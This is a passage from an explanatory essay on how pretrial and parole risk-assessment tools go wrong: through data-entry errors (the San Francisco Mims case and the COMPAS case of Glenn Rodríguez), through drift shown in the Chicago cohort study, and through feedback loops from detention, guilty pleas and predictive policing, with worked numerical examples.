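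If a man's record wrongly lists seven criminal history points instead of six, he moves into the next bracket, which is worth 24 points. His total rises to 43, which is medium risk, and he loses the extra five days of credit. The error affects only him. If his record is right but the table lists 24 points instead of 16 for his bracket, every man with four to six criminal history points scores eight points too high. In the group that Hester and Labrecque studied, that would be about 6,200 men.

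An error in a risk tool's formula produces the same wrong score whenever the same answers are entered, so a tester can find it by scoring one made-up person. This test doesn't find input errors, because the software is correctly scoring the wrong answers. To find those, someone has to check the answers against the person's record, and in San Francisco that happened too late.

### The San Francisco score

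On 16 July 2017, Edward French, a 71-year-old film scout, was on Twin Peaks, a hill overlooking San Francisco, to photograph the sunrise. Lamonte Mims and Fantasy Decuir stole his camera, and one of them, Decuir according to prosecutors, shot him. KTVU's *Jury convicts man and woman of murder in 2017 Twin Peaks killing* (2024) reports that a jury convicted both of first-degree murder. A judge later sentenced them to life without parole.

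Police had arrested Mims on 4 July for possessing a gun while he was on probation for an earlier felony. A week later, Judge Sharon Reardon released him with regular check-ins, as his PSA report recommended. The Pretrial Diversion Project, a non-profit, prepared these reports for the sheriff.

The error was in the answer to the last of the PSA's nine questions, whether the person has served a previous sentence in jail or prison. ABC7 News reported that the answer on the form was "no", although Mims had spent three months in jail in neighbouring San Mateo County. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) reports that the project's head, Nancy Rubin, said someone had miscalculated the number of days Mims had spent in jail. The two accounts are compatible if staff had counted too few days for the sentence to qualify. Rubin promised to retrain staff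 to recognise the different ways jail sentences appear on criminal records.

KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that Mims had six points, which meant release with conditions. The missing answer would have added two more and changed the recommendation to no release. A friend of French's called the mistake a "one point error", and both numbers may be right, because two raw points can amount to one step on the PSA's final scale.

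The judge and lawyers could have found the mistake. Rubin said that the score comes in a packet with the defendant's criminal history, so they should have had the San Mateo sentence in front of them. The prosecutor told the judge that he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared to account for everything in his file. He asked only that Mims report four times a week if released. A defence lawyer who noticed the error would have had little reason to mention it, since it helped the client.

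Nobody rechecked the form until after the killing. Rubin then wrote to the court that her staff would not have recommended release if the score had been correct, ABC7 reported. The judge could still have released Mims, so WGBH goes too far in writing that a miscalculation "ended in murder". Officials at the foundation behind the PSA complained that the bail industry was exploiting the case. One murder doesn't measure how well the tool works, and it is a poor guide to which errors are common. If the same mistake had added two points to someone else's score, that person might have stayed in jail, and reporters would have had no crime to trace back to the form.

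One proposed improvement to the PSA would not have helped here. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) suggests a model that gives an error rate with each prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. That rate describes how often the model is wrong about people with a given set of answers, so it would have been the same whether a "no" was true or false.

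### How often staff enter wrong answers

After French's death, a spokesman for the San Francisco district attorney told WGBH that staff had miscalculated scores "on many occasions", but gave no count. The first measured rate appeared nine years later, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026). It cites a check in which the sheriff's staff reviewed 22 PSA forms and found them 98% accurate, against a goal of 85%.

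The 98% is probably the share of individual answers that were correct. It cannot be the share of forms without a mistake, because 21 correct forms out of 22 would be 95%. Twenty-two forms have 198 answers, so four wrong answers would give 98%. Those four could all be on one form or on four different forms, which would be 18% of the sample. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about one form in six contains at least one mistake. If only 85% of answers were correct, which was the sheriff's goal, about three forms in four would contain one. Many of these mistakes would not change the recommendation, but the single wrong answer on the Mims form did.

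The court objected that 22 forms were far too few, because the agency (now called SF Pretrial) had completed 8,134 in 2025. An error on one form in a hundred would affect about 80 people a year, and a sample of 22 would miss it four times out of five. The court had a reason to stress the check's weaknesses, because it was defending its decision to move the work to the county's probation department, but its arithmetic is sound. The sheriff's office had not formally evaluated the contract until 2025.

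It is even harder to find out how often two people scoring the same file would agree. Few agreement rates have been published, and there seem to be none for the PSA in San Francisco or for the New York parole form. Scorers can disagree without anyone being careless, because criminal records can be ambiguous and some tools require the scorer's opinion, which can't be checked against a record.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

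New York's parole board uses COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described how it scored one prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Police arrested Rodríguez at 16 for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without breaking a prison rule, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had a job waiting for him. The parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct as one significant concern.

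That score seemed odd for a man with his record. COMPAS uses the official disciplinary record, but in question 19 of New York's version, a staff member also judges whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". On Rodríguez's form, the staff member answered "yes".

Rodríguez knew many prisoners with histories similar to his, and some let him see their results. One man's answers matched his except for question 19. In another case, staff redid a man's assessment and changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez could not see the formula, but the second case showed that question 19 could matter a great deal. His own score would not necessarily fall as far, because the weight of one answer might depend on the others.

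He also saw forms on which assessors had answered "no" for men who had been violent within the past two years. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to evidence on whether scorers agree. The assessors were judging different men, so the forms can't show how often scorers disagree, but it is very unlikely that the assessors all meant the same thing by "notable".

Rodríguez complained to a supervisor. In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change and that the old assessment must not go to the board again, but nobody redid it. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score. The commissioners granted him parole anyway, after one of them remarked on how young he had been at the time of the crime. He left prison in mid-May, ten months after the first refusal, according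 to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Wexler argues there that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he could have examined how COMPAS worked.

### What trade secrecy hid

Rodríguez could see the mistake in his answers, but he could not see how much each answer counted because the manufacturer kept the COMPAS formula secret. He could only tell the board that the answer was wrong and that other men's scores had changed. A prisoner scored with PATTERN can use its public table to subtract the points for a wrong answer and show the result to whoever is deciding.

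But the prison's staff could have corrected the form without knowing the weights, so secrecy does not explain their failure to do so. They could have entered "no" and run the program again, as they had for the other man. A rule requiring the prison to rescore prisoners after admitting an error would probably have helped Rodríguez more than access to the formula. Access matters most for errors that a prisoner cannot see on the form. If COMPAS had contained a wrong weight, as the Dutch software did, comparing forms would not have exposed it, because the same mistake would have affected every score.

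Companies defend secrecy by arguing that rivals could copy a published formula, which would discourage investment in new tools. Wexler replies that a judge can order a company to show its method only to the defence and forbid the defence to share it. She points to STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, whose makers let defendants inspect the code on such terms and still claimed 54% of the American market. When a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of its own DNA program, expert witnesses quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. The case supports her claim that outsiders find problems when they have access, though it involved a DNA program rather than a risk score.

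Her remedy works best in a criminal trial, where a judge can order disclosure. Rodríguez was before a parole board, so he would have had to bring a court case first. Six years after his release, Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reported that Fordham law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the board's use of COMPAS.

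## Risk scores that went out of date in Chicago

Drift can make a risk score wrong even when the formula, the software and every answer are right. The clearest measurement of this in criminal justice comes from Chicago. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models on one generation of the city's children and applied them to children born roughly ten years later. The two main models overpredicted arrests by 56% and 89%.

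The researchers built these models for the study, and no court used them. Many of the young people in the study presumably never appeared before a judge. But the researchers had the same facts about both generations, which courts almost never have.

### Two generations of children

The data came from a project that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children in Chicago neighbourhoods. Interviewers visited the children's homes, returned twice over about five years, and interviewed a random sample of the participants again between 2011 and 2013. Researchers matched 1,057 of them to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The older group were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s.

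Montana and colleagues used two models to predict whether police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24. One model used six facts: sex, race or ethnicity, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, the caregiver's marital status and the caregiver's immigrant generation. The other used 35, including household income, parents' education, aggression and violent crime in the neighbourhood.

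They trained both models on the older group and then compared predictions with actual arrests in each group. To measure calibration, they fitted a line relating actual arrests to predicted ones, where a slope of 1 is perfect. A slope of 0.53 means roughly 53 arrests for every 100 predicted, so the predictions are 89% too high (1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89).

| Model | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Slope, older group | Slope, younger group |
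|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 35 facts | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Two other statistical methods gave similar results. The second row matters most for courts because the larger model still ranked the younger group about as well as the older one. Its AUC of 0.712 is slightly higher than the PSA's in Kentucky, though the two tools predict different things, so this doesn't show that the larger model is better. A court that checked only the AUC would have seen little reason to stop using a model whose predictions were 56% too high.

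The researchers also found that the old models' ranking of people had worsened somewhat. They trained new models on the younger group and compared them with the old ones. On average, only 53% of the people in the top quarter under an old model were also in the top quarter under the new one. When they varied the method and the facts used in models for the older group, the overlap was 65 to 98%, so they attributed the lower overlap to the change between generations. This finding is less certain than the calibration result. The comparison slightly favors their conclusion because the models for the older group all learned from the same people, and any two models trained on different small samples will disagree somewhat.

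### Whether the error differed by race

The old models were well calibrated for each racial group in the older generation but overpredicted arrests for each group in the younger one. If the paper lists the slopes in the same order as the groups, the six-fact model's predictions were too high by 122% for white and other participants, 67% for Black participants and 104% for Latino participants. The groups had only 242, 386 and 424 members across both generations, so the differences between them are uncertain.

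Montana and colleagues conclude that this bias is distinct from racial bias, since it appears within every group. That seems right, but drift can still harm one group more than another. Suppose a model predicts 50% for a Black defendant whose true risk is 30%, and 20% for a white defendant whose true risk is 9%. The error for the Black defendant is proportionally smaller, but it is larger in percentage points (20 against 11) and more likely to push him over a detention threshold. Sampson (2026), a co-author of the study, reports in the essay *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* that arrests fell most between the generations among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth.

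### Why more information did not remove it

A model learns by comparing people, but everyone in the older group grew up in the same city during the same years, so the data cannot show how much the period itself contributed to their arrests. The model includes that contribution in the baseline risk it assigns to everyone. That baseline is wrong for people who grow up in a different period, however thoroughly the model accounts for their family or character.

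According to Sampson, drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder fell by nearly 100%. By age 20, people born in the mid-1990s had half the arrest rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the decline about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing.

The researchers tried several ways of removing the error. Adding census data about each person's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17 made no difference. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend most on police discretion, gave nearly identical results. The error also remained when they looked only at people with very low self-control.

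Including criminal records reduced the overprediction slightly. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had warned that tools trained on one generation might be poorly calibrated for the next, and asked whether a person's record could correct for this. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at 17 and 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the predictions were still 67% and 35% too high. This is the most relevant result for courts, whose tools rely heavily on criminal history. A shorter prediction window, closer to those of real tools, gave similar results.

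The study did not measure the error in the PSA or COMPAS. It covered one city and a general population, and the researchers want others to repeat it with people who already have arrests or convictions. The direction of the error could also differ elsewhere. Many of the declines have since stopped or reversed, and a model trained on a quiet period would underestimate risk in a more violent one. Drift depends on what happens in the city, so the "half-life" that *Risk Decay* (2020) proposes for risk tools is misleading if it suggests a steady loss of accuracy that a court could schedule for.

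### From 40% to 25%

An invented example shows how a model can become badly calibrated while its AUC stays the same. Researchers train a model on 1,000 people, 400 of whom are arrested again within two years. The model gives each person a risk of 20, 40 or 60%, which the court calls low, medium and high. Some years later, the court is still using the model, but only 250 of every 1,000 people are arrested again within two years.

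| Predicted risk | People at first | With a new arrest | People later | With a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 450 | 50 (11%) |
| 40% (medium) | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| 60% (high) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 350 | 150 (43%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

At first, the predictions match the outcomes exactly. Later, the model predicts that 380 people will have new arrests (90 + 80 + 210), but 250 do, so it overpredicts by 52%, about as much as the larger Chicago model.

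The problem is most visible in the high-risk category. It still contains 350 people, but only 43% of them have a new arrest, which is close to the earlier rate for the medium-risk category. If judges detain everyone in the high-risk category, 57% of those detained would have stayed free of arrest, compared with 40% when the model was new.

In both periods, 60% of the people with a new arrest and 27% of the others had a high score, and the shares with medium and low scores in each group were also the same. The AUC depends on these shares and not on how many people have a new arrest, so it is 0.70 in both periods (counting a tied pair as half).

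Montana and colleagues argue that a ranking is not enough for courts to decide whom to concentrate on, because the harm from a wrong decision depends on a person's actual risk. Even a perfect ranking of a very safe group puts somebody at the top, though that person poses little risk. They compare this to withdrawing life support, where doctors consider the patient's own chance of survival and not whether other patients have a better one.

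### Bail reform as a cause of drift

In Chicago, the drift came from changes in the city at large, but courts can also cause it themselves. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), examined the use of risk tools in bail reform, where legislators hope to send fewer poor and low-risk defendants to jail. Developers build these tools with records from before the reform. The reform then introduces supervision, text-message reminders and help with transport to court, which are meant to get more people to return. If these measures work, the old records overstate how often people will miss court. Koepke and Robinson call predictions based on such outdated records "zombie predictions".

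The better a county's reminders work, the more its scores exaggerate the risk of missing court, and the more people a judge may detain who would have turned up. The scores are probably too high, but by how much depends on how well the local services work, so the error has to be measured in each place.

Lowering everyone's score by the same amount probably wouldn't fix the problem either. A text message helps someone who forgets court dates, and a bus ticket helps someone without a car, but neither does much about a person who intends to flee. If past missed hearings predicted future ones mainly because people forgot, a record of missed hearings should now count for less.

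It is also hard to decide what the score should predict. Suppose 36% of defendants with certain answers miss court without reminders, and 24% miss it with them. While researchers collect their data, half of these defendants are in a pilot programme that sends reminders, so the researchers see an average of 30% and build that into the model. The model will then predict too many missed hearings if the county extends the programme to everyone, and too few if the county ends it.

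*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes up Koepke and Robinson's warning and recommends modelling the risk under each intervention separately. In this example, the judge would see both 36% and 24% and could tell that a reminder might be enough. Such a model stays correct when the county changes who gets reminders, but it needs a record of who got them during the pilot and a fair comparison between those who did and those who did not. It would still go out of date if the 36% changed for another reason, as arrest rates did in Chicago.

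### Shifting every score or refitting the model

Recalibration is easy when only the overall level of risk has changed. In the 40-to-25 example, a single correction fixes every score. The odds of a new arrest, which are the number of people who have one divided by the number who don't, fell by half, from 400/600 to 250/750. Halving each person's odds turns 60% into 43%, 40% into 25% and 20% into 11%, which match the rates in the table. If "high" risk begins at 50%, nobody is in that category after the correction.

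A county can estimate that correction from a modest number of cases. With 500 completed cases, it would know the overall rate to within about four percentage points. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the effect of a similar correction in lending. Models applied to a later period were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points, and recalibration reduced this to between 0.5 and 3 points. But the researchers stress that nobody could apply this correction in practice, because it used outcomes from the later period, which a lender would not yet have.

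One policy in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), another study of loans, recalibrates a model every year using the previous year's borrowers. Courts could not do that with a two-year reoffending score, because the previous year's defendants would not yet have two-year outcomes.

An equal shift also fails when some facts no longer predict arrest as they used to. The 200 people in the example with a predicted risk of 40% might include 100 who have that score because they are young and 100 who have it because of old drug convictions. If police then made fewer drug arrests, 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second might be newly arrested. Halving the odds would give the correct average of 25% (50 out of 200), but the prediction would be 15 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. Any equal shift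 would still give both groups the same prediction, so the researchers have to refit the model by estimating the weight of each fact again.

Checking calibration by score would miss this, because 25% of people with a predicted risk of 25% are in fact arrested again. If predictions also match outcomes for each answer separately, the shift is enough.

In Chicago, both the starting risk and the weights had changed. For a person whose other factors add up to zero, the starting risk was 32% in the older group's model and 15.5% in the younger group's. The weights for being male and for low self-control hardly changed. Having a single caregiver counted for much more in the younger group (0.68, up from 0.16), and having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from lowering the risk to raising it. That reversal is weak evidence about immigrant families, because the new weight was barely statistically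 significant and different weights shifted when the researchers changed the set of facts. The reason to refit the model is that the weights as a whole were unstable.

But refitting the weights needs far more data than shifting the scores. The new weight for family poverty was −0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.41 to 0.19, so we cannot tell from the younger group alone whether poverty now raises or lowers the risk. A county that refitted a dozen weights on so few people might replace an old error with a random one. It would do better to shift the scores first and refit once it has enough cases. As a compromise, Montana and colleagues suggest keeping the older cases but giving recent ones more weight, though they say this would need testing.

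RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, shows why even an institution that is willing to retrain its tool on new data may not do so. Judges consider RisCanvi's ratings when they decide on parole. It predicts whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. Some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so staff have to apply complicated legal rules to each case to decide whether the return counts. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that staff don't do this regularly and that the tool often lacks up-to-date training data.

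Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program and checked its results against existing labels for releases between 2010 and 2015. This gave them about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as the current version of RisCanvi was trained on. They report that their new models are significantly more accurate and have smaller differences in error rates between groups. They changed the modelling method as well as the data, so the improvement doesn't measure how out of date the old model was. The most recent releases in their test data were in 2019, because the five-year wait for those ended only in 2024.

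Sampson argues that updating alone cannot solve the problem and that models must also account for how the meaning of risk factors changes between generations. Regular refitting would capture part of this change, but always with a delay.

### How often anyone checks

There seems to be no recent national count of how often American courts revalidate their tools. Movement Alliance Project, a campaign group, cites a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute in which only 45% of jurisdictions had validation studies. A jurisdiction needed only one study to be counted, so the share that tests repeatedly must be lower. The group also gathered information on validation for 33 jurisdictions through its own interviews, and outsiders had carried out fewer than half of the studies it found.

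A 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) found that close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a pretrial tool, and that nearly half had introduced one within the previous five years. Many of those tools were too new in 2019 to need a second test, but any still in use have now been in use for at least seven years. Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Scan of Practice* reports that tools that courts had bought or borrowed tended not to have been validated on the local population at all.

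Some places test their risk tools repeatedly. Congress requires the yearly review of PATTERN, and Federal Probation (2024), a journal of the federal courts, published a revalidation of the federal pretrial tool. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* lists earlier retests of the PSA in Kentucky, Texas and California. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* explains that a state law, SB 36, required every pretrial agency that uses a risk tool to validate it by July 2021 and requires revalidation at least every three years. Retesting does little about drift unless the agency then corrects the scores.

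New York City went much longer without an update. Montana and colleagues report that the city's tool for predicting missed court dates, built in 2003, stayed in use unchanged until 2020.

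## Feedback between risk scores, detention and the criminal record

The Chicago models went wrong because the city changed. But even if nothing else changes, a risk score can alter the facts that staff enter the next time they score the same person. This is a feedback loop, in which a tool's output changes the data used for its later outputs.

In the feedback loop that matters most for bail, a high risk score makes detention more likely, and detention makes a guilty plea more likely. The resulting conviction goes on the defendant's record, which raises their next score.

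### From a high score to a conviction

Judges can ignore a risk score, so the claim that scores affect detention needs evidence. Some comes from Kentucky, where Albright studied a change in what judges saw. After June 2011, judges saw a recommendation for lenient bail for defendants at the top of the "moderate" category, but not for defendants with almost the same score at the bottom of the "high" category. The predictions themselves stayed the same. In a summary of the results, Albright reports that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%.

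A risk score can reduce detention overall. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers) compared defendants booked just before and just after a policy change that introduced a score. Detention fell, apparently mostly among poor defendants, and some of them may have avoided a conviction as a result. But the feedback loop requires only that, under the same tool, a high score leads to detention more often than a low one.

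Showing that detention causes convictions is harder, because judges tend to detain people with serious charges and long records, whom courts might convict more often anyway. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) addresses this problem by using the random assignment of bail judges, some of whom are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient one are each randomly assigned 1,000 cases. The strict judge detains 100 more people, and 14 more of her defendants are convicted. If the bail judge affects convictions only through detention, then detention raised the chance of conviction for those 100 people by 14 percentage points.

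In a study of more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, pretrial release reduced the chance of conviction by an estimated 14 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Most of the reduction came from guilty pleas, which were 10.8 points less likely after release. The estimate applies to borderline defendants, whom some judges would detain and others would release.

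*Distortion of Justice* uses a similar method on Philadelphia alone, where the magistrate who sets bail has no further role in the case. It estimates that detention raises the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, against an average conviction rate of 49%. Both studies cover Philadelphia, but their estimates differ by a factor of two, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both attribute most of it to guilty pleas. *Locked up and awaiting trial* (DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, 2025) also found higher odds of conviction among people who spent a week or more in jail, according to APPR's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*.

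A guilty plea is often the quickest way out of jail. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017) explains that prosecutors routinely offer people detained on minor charges probation or a sentence equal to the time already served. Someone who might lose a job or a flat has a strong reason to accept, even with a good defence, but pleading guilty gives up the chance of a dismissal or acquittal. Among felony defendants detained in the 75 largest American counties, one in five later had the charges dismissed or won an acquittal, according to figures cited in *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021).

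The evidence on whether detention increases later crime is mixed. Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect, whereas DeMichele and colleagues found higher odds of a later arrest. Both may be right, because a net figure can include the weeks in jail, when a person has little opportunity to offend, and that reduction could offset an increase after release. Dobbie and colleagues also found that detention reduced formal employment. This would be a second way for detention to raise later risk scores, in any tool that counts work or income, as the Dutch OxRec does.

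The last two steps follow from the rules, so no experiment is needed to establish them. A conviction goes on the record, and *Triage Score* (2026) notes that eight of the PSA's nine inputs are criminal history factors.

### Two men with the same record

A simplified tool, modelled on the PSA, gives three points for a pending charge, one for a past conviction and two for a past jail sentence. Adam and Ben are both 30 and have no record when police arrest each of them for shoplifting. A clerk confuses Ben with another man of the same name and enters that man's pending charge as Ben's.

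Adam has no points and goes home, and the prosecutor later drops his case. Ben has three points, and the judge detains him. After a month he pleads guilty in return for a 30-day sentence, which he has already served.

Two years later, police arrest both men again. Someone has since removed the incorrect entry from Ben's file. Adam still has no points, and Ben again has three, one for the conviction and two for the jail sentence. Every answer on Ben's second form is correct, so comparing it with his record would reveal nothing wrong, although the same kind of check would have caught the San Francisco error.

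Nobody retrained the tool between the two arrests. Its points stayed the same while Ben's record changed, so a formula that nobody has touched for 20 years can take part in this loop. (It would also fall outside the EU AI Act's clause on feedback loops, which covers systems that keep learning in use.)

Most men in Ben's position would not follow his path, because detention changes the verdict only in some cases. To see the average effect, suppose that judges detain 30% of people with a low score and 60% of people with a high one, and that courts convict 50% of released defendants and 64% of detained ones. Suppose also that anyone convicted after the first arrest has a high score at the second. Only the 14-point gap between the conviction rates comes from research.

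| | 1,000 men like Adam | 1,000 men like Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detentions, first arrest | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Convictions, first arrest | 542 | 584 | 42 |
| Detentions, second arrest | 463 | 475 | 13 |
| Convictions, second arrest | 565 | 567 | 2 |

The clerk's mistake leads to 42 extra convictions, or about 19 if the true effect of detention is 6.2 points. Those convictions lead to 13 extra detentions at the second arrest and about two more convictions. Detentions also rise in Adam's group, since many of those men now have a conviction. On these figures, the effect of one mistake on the group shrinks quickly, but for the 42 men it lasts as long as the tool counts the conviction, and none of them could prove that he was one of the 42.

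### What repeated scoring does in a simulation

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, examined what happens when the same person's risk is assessed many times. He imagined a parole officer who decides at each meeting whether a parolee is high risk. In his example, a high-risk label brings restrictions such as a curfew, which make it harder to keep a job and increase the chance of another high-risk label.

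He modelled this with an urn that starts with one blue ball, for "high risk", and one red ball, for "low risk". Each assessment is a random draw, and the drawn ball goes back with *k* more of the same colour. *k* can be a fraction such as 0.1 if the balls are treated as weights. When *k* is large, each label has a large effect on the next one.

Everyone starts with a 50% chance of a high-risk label. The table shows the chance at the second assessment.

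| *k* | After a high-risk label | After a low-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% |

Laufer ran 30 simulated defendants through 15 assessments each. With *k* at 0.1, they all stayed fairly near 50%. With *k* at 10, most moved quickly towards 0 or 100%, even though they started out identical. His long-run formula implies that about 93% of people end up between 30 and 70% when *k* is 0.1, and that about 81% end up below 10% or above 90% when *k* is 10.

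A one-time validation would not expose this. At the first assessment in the simulation, everyone has the same risk, so no tool could achieve an AUC above 0.5. After ten assessments with *k* at 10, people's actual risks differ, and a score based on their past labels would rank them very well and could also be well calibrated. The tool would pass because the earlier labels had created those differences. A study that began at the tenth assessment would miss the unfairness because it would have no record that a man at 95% risk and a man at 5% had once had the same risk.

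How much this matters for courts depends on the size of *k*, and Laufer calls his results "purely theoretical". The example of Adam and Ben gives a rough idea of the effect's size. One detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, and a conviction raises the chance of the next detention by 30 points, so the first detention makes the second 4.2 points more likely. The corresponding gap in the urn is 4.8 points when *k* is 0.1 and 83 points when it is 10, so the effect through guilty pleas looks much closer to the simulation with the smaller *k*. Lost jobs, broken families and closer supervision would add to this effect, but nobody seems to have measured the total.

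Old events also never lose weight in the urn, whereas the PSA gives recent missed hearings more weight than old ones. The simulations do not support a claim in the paper's abstract that a tiny bias between groups can grow over repeated decisions. They contain no groups, and in this kind of urn the average stays where it started. If one group begins at 52% and another at 50%, the spread within each group grows, but the groups remain two points apart on average whatever *k* is.

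### How patrols reach a court's score

Criminal records also depend on where police look. Some forces have used software to predict where crime will happen and sent patrols there. The patrols find offences, and staff feed data on those offences back into the software.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this kind of feedback with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, each with its own colour, and draws a ball each morning to decide which to visit. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that area's colour to the urn. Visits find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B has 52% of the crime and should get 52% of the visits.

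Suppose 60% of the balls in the urn belong to B. B then gets 60% of the visits, so the chance of adding a B ball on a given day is 6.6% (60% of 11%), while the chance of adding an A ball is 4% (40% of 10%). B therefore gets 62% of new balls, which raises its share of the urn. When its share is 90%, it gets 91% of new balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B. If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

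The simulation then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn. Based on their estimated rates of drug use, 56.7% of police should have gone to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there moved towards 100%.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports come in regardless of where police are sent. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the police, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

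The complete runaway may also be partly a product of the simple urn model. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. All the runaway results come from simulations rather than the records of a real police force. Zilka and colleagues report that Kent Police and London's Metropolitan Police used PredPol and later abandoned it.

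Zilka and colleagues argue that policing affects courts through risk scores. Many of these scores count earlier arrests and implicitly assume that a person's chance of arrest doesn't depend on the neighbourhood. For example, two people who carry drugs equally often might each have a 10% chance of arrest per year under even patrols. If patrols shift so that one has an 18% chance and the other 2%, over five years the first would average 0.9 arrests and the second 0.1.

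Validation would again make the score look accurate, because the person with the longer record has a 33% chance of a new arrest over the next two years and the other person has a 4% chance. The patrols have affected both the score's input and the outcome used to check the score. The yearly reviews of PATTERN, the US federal prison tool, count new arrests, so they can have the same problem. Counting convictions, as the British reconviction score does, removes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but police still have to discover the offence first. Ensign and colleagues suggest giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas, which requires a record of where the patrols went.

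### Outcomes that detention hides

Detention also removes evidence about whether a score was right, because researchers know the outcome (the "label") only for people whom a judge released. This problem, called selective labels, also limited the data behind the PSA. If judges detained everyone with a high score, researchers could not learn from the outcomes whether any of those scores were wrong.

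The known outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a strict judge releases the 60 of 100 defendants she trusts most, and six of them miss court. Anyone using only her records would see a 10% rate. A lenient judge, randomly assigned 100 similar defendants, releases 90, and 18 of them, or 20%, miss court.

If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did, comparing their records gives the missed-hearing rate for people only the strict judge would detain. The lenient judge released 30 more people and had 12 more missed hearings, so that rate is 40%. The comparison gives no information about the ten people both judges would detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for judging the accuracy of bail decisions despite the missing outcomes for detained people. Such comparisons need many judges and random assignment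 of cases, which a small county may not have.

### When a correct warning looks false

Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. A high score may lead to help that prevents the missed court date it predicted, and the records then make the prediction look false.

Suppose 40% of a group of defendants miss court without supervision and 20% miss it with supervision. A county supervises anyone whose predicted risk is above 30% and retrains its model every year on the previous year's results.

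| Year | Predicted risk | Supervision | Defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% |

The first prediction was right about what would happen without supervision. After the first year, retraining removes the warning, the county withdraws supervision, and missed hearings double. The next retraining restores the warning. Each new prediction exactly matches the latest data, but the model is wrong every year because the county changes supervision in response to the prediction.

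Retraining on newer cases would help against what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", but here retraining causes the problem. As with court reminders, the county would need to estimate the risk separately with and without supervision.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. They worked out when repeated retraining stops changing a model. In one of their examples, a simplified version of the supervision problem, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

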